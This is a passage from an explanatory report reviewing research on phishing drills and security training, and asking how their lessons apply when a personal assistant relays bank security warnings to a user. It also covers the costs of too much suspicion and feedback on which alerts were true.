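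Studies of phishing drills have had conflicting results. According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), large reviews have been inconclusive, and in some recent studies that did find an improvement, most people hadn't read the training material. The drills may therefore work mainly by reminding people that scams exist.

A 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues found that voluntary training after someone clicked on a phishing email didn't help and sometimes made people more vulnerable, as described in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025). Tóth and colleagues studied compulsory training instead. During 2024, they sent more than 1,300 employees of 20 related companies up to ten fake phishing emails each. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within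 six months.

Compulsory training may well work better, but this study can't show how much of the improvement the training caused. All the employees were in the programme, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The emails also differed greatly. A fake notification from a project-tracking program fooled 36% of the people who got it, while an alert about personal data on the dark web fooled nobody. If the later emails were less convincing, the staff would seem to have improved even if they had not.

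Most of the fake security warnings fooled relatively few people. About 3% fell for a message about unusual sign-in activity, compared with 11% for a fake request from the personnel department to update their details. Employees may have learned to distrust alarming emails. That would protect them from planted warnings, but it could also lead them to ignore a real sign-in alert. The drills included no real alerts, so they didn't test this.

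*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing drills that a large university ran between 2016 and 2020, with 19,341 employees. People who clicked in one drill clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Much of this gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

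So the drills may have made the people who failed them slightly more careless. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people were emboldened when they clicked and nothing bad happened. In support of this, employees who engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

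The increase largely disappeared when the page focused on emotions or mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious messages. It was slightly larger when the page pointed out clues in the email. This suggests that people benefit more from learning what to do than from studying one scam in detail. But each drill had its own page, so some of the difference may have come from the emails.

### Do the lessons carry over to an assistant?

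In the university drills, people who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next when it used similar persuasion. The lessons people learn from a drill therefore seem to depend partly on the kind of message, and may not carry over to warnings from an assistant. Email training also teaches people to look for clues, such as poor spelling, that an assistant may remove. None of these drills delivered a warning through an assistant.

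An employer or bank could run such drills, but they would make true warnings a smaller share of the warnings people see. With one realistic drill a month, Marta would get about 138 warnings in ten years instead of 18, and fewer than 2% would be true. If she couldn't tell the drills from the rest, she would be right to ignore all of them, because even the one-hour password change is worthwhile only if more than 5% of warnings are true. With one drill a year, about 9% would be true. Telling Marta beforehand that a session is practice would avoid this problem, though she might learn less about how she behaves when she isn't expecting a test.

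There is also little evidence on how long the lessons last. Vicente and Matute's online experiments took about 15 minutes, and the students in the capsule simulation took the test in the same session as their training. Tóth and colleagues followed employees for a year, but the training continued throughout, and awareness fluctuated as new people joined. HAT-Lab recorded only whether people intended to be more cautious. Hydari and colleagues note that in earlier research the effects of training often faded or failed to carry over to new kinds of message.

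### How much suspicion is too much?

Skitka's explanation of the errors cut the share of wrong directives that students followed by 21 percentage points, from 64% to 43%. Suppose a course reduced Marta's response to false warnings by the same amount, but also reduced her response to true ones by x. With q as the share of warnings that are true, C as the cost of acting and L as the loss from a break-in, the course helps her only if

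(1 − q) × 0.21 × C > q × x × (L − C).

When acting on a warning means a one-hour password change, the course benefits her overall only if x, the increase in the share of true warnings she ignores, is below about 7 percentage points. When acting means a five-hour freeze, x can be as high as 44 percentage points.

General suspicion of warnings does the most harm when the safe response is easy. A course for people like Marta should encourage them to change a password through the bank's own app without much proof that a warning is real, and to reserve their suspicion for instructions to move money or use a link. A test at the end should include real alerts as well as fake ones.

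### Finding out which warnings were true

People can learn to judge a source from experience, but only if they find out whether it was right. In experiments where an adviser was always wrong, feedback reduced its influence. Marta seldom finds out whether an alert was right, so if she ignores one and loses nothing, she may decide it was false, even though a thief may have tried and failed.

What she does learn could also make her think her assistant is less accurate than it is. A false alarm is easy to recognise once she has checked it, but when she acts on a true warning in time, there is no loss to remember. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people's behaviour more than its successes did, which would make the problem worse.

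Marta gets too few warnings to work out what share are true, even with a complete record. Her bank sees the same kind of alert for many thousands of customers, so it could work out that share far more precisely.

The bank could include that rate in the alert, for example by saying that about one in five alerts of this kind turns out to be a real break-in. After settling a case, it could also send the result, such as "The sign-in on 3 May came from your own phone." Her assistant could attach the result to the original warning and keep a separate record for each source, so that her cousin's false alarms didn't count against the bank. The assistant would need to mark unresolved cases as unknown, because counting every warning without a later loss as false would repeat Marta's mistake.

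The assistant should also record what it advised. Otherwise, a warning that correctly reported a break-in but included a harmful link would look like a success, and Marta would learn to trust the assistant's instructions because its claims were often true.

Employers are in a better position to give feedback because many already ask staff to report suspicious messages. The security team could answer each report by saying whether the message was dangerous or harmless, so that people also learned what a genuine alert looks like. This would reach few people unless more of them reported messages, since staff in the university drills reported only about 6% of the fake emails. Staff who had reported one fake email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else, but this may only mean that the same careful people kept reporting.

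None of the experiments on training tested these proposals with relayed warnings. Feedback could also help attackers, because someone who can plant a warning in Marta's email may be able to plant a second message confirming that the first was genuine. The assistant should therefore accept results only through a channel the attacker can't write to, such as a direct connection to the bank, and Marta should be able to see the same result in the bank's own app.
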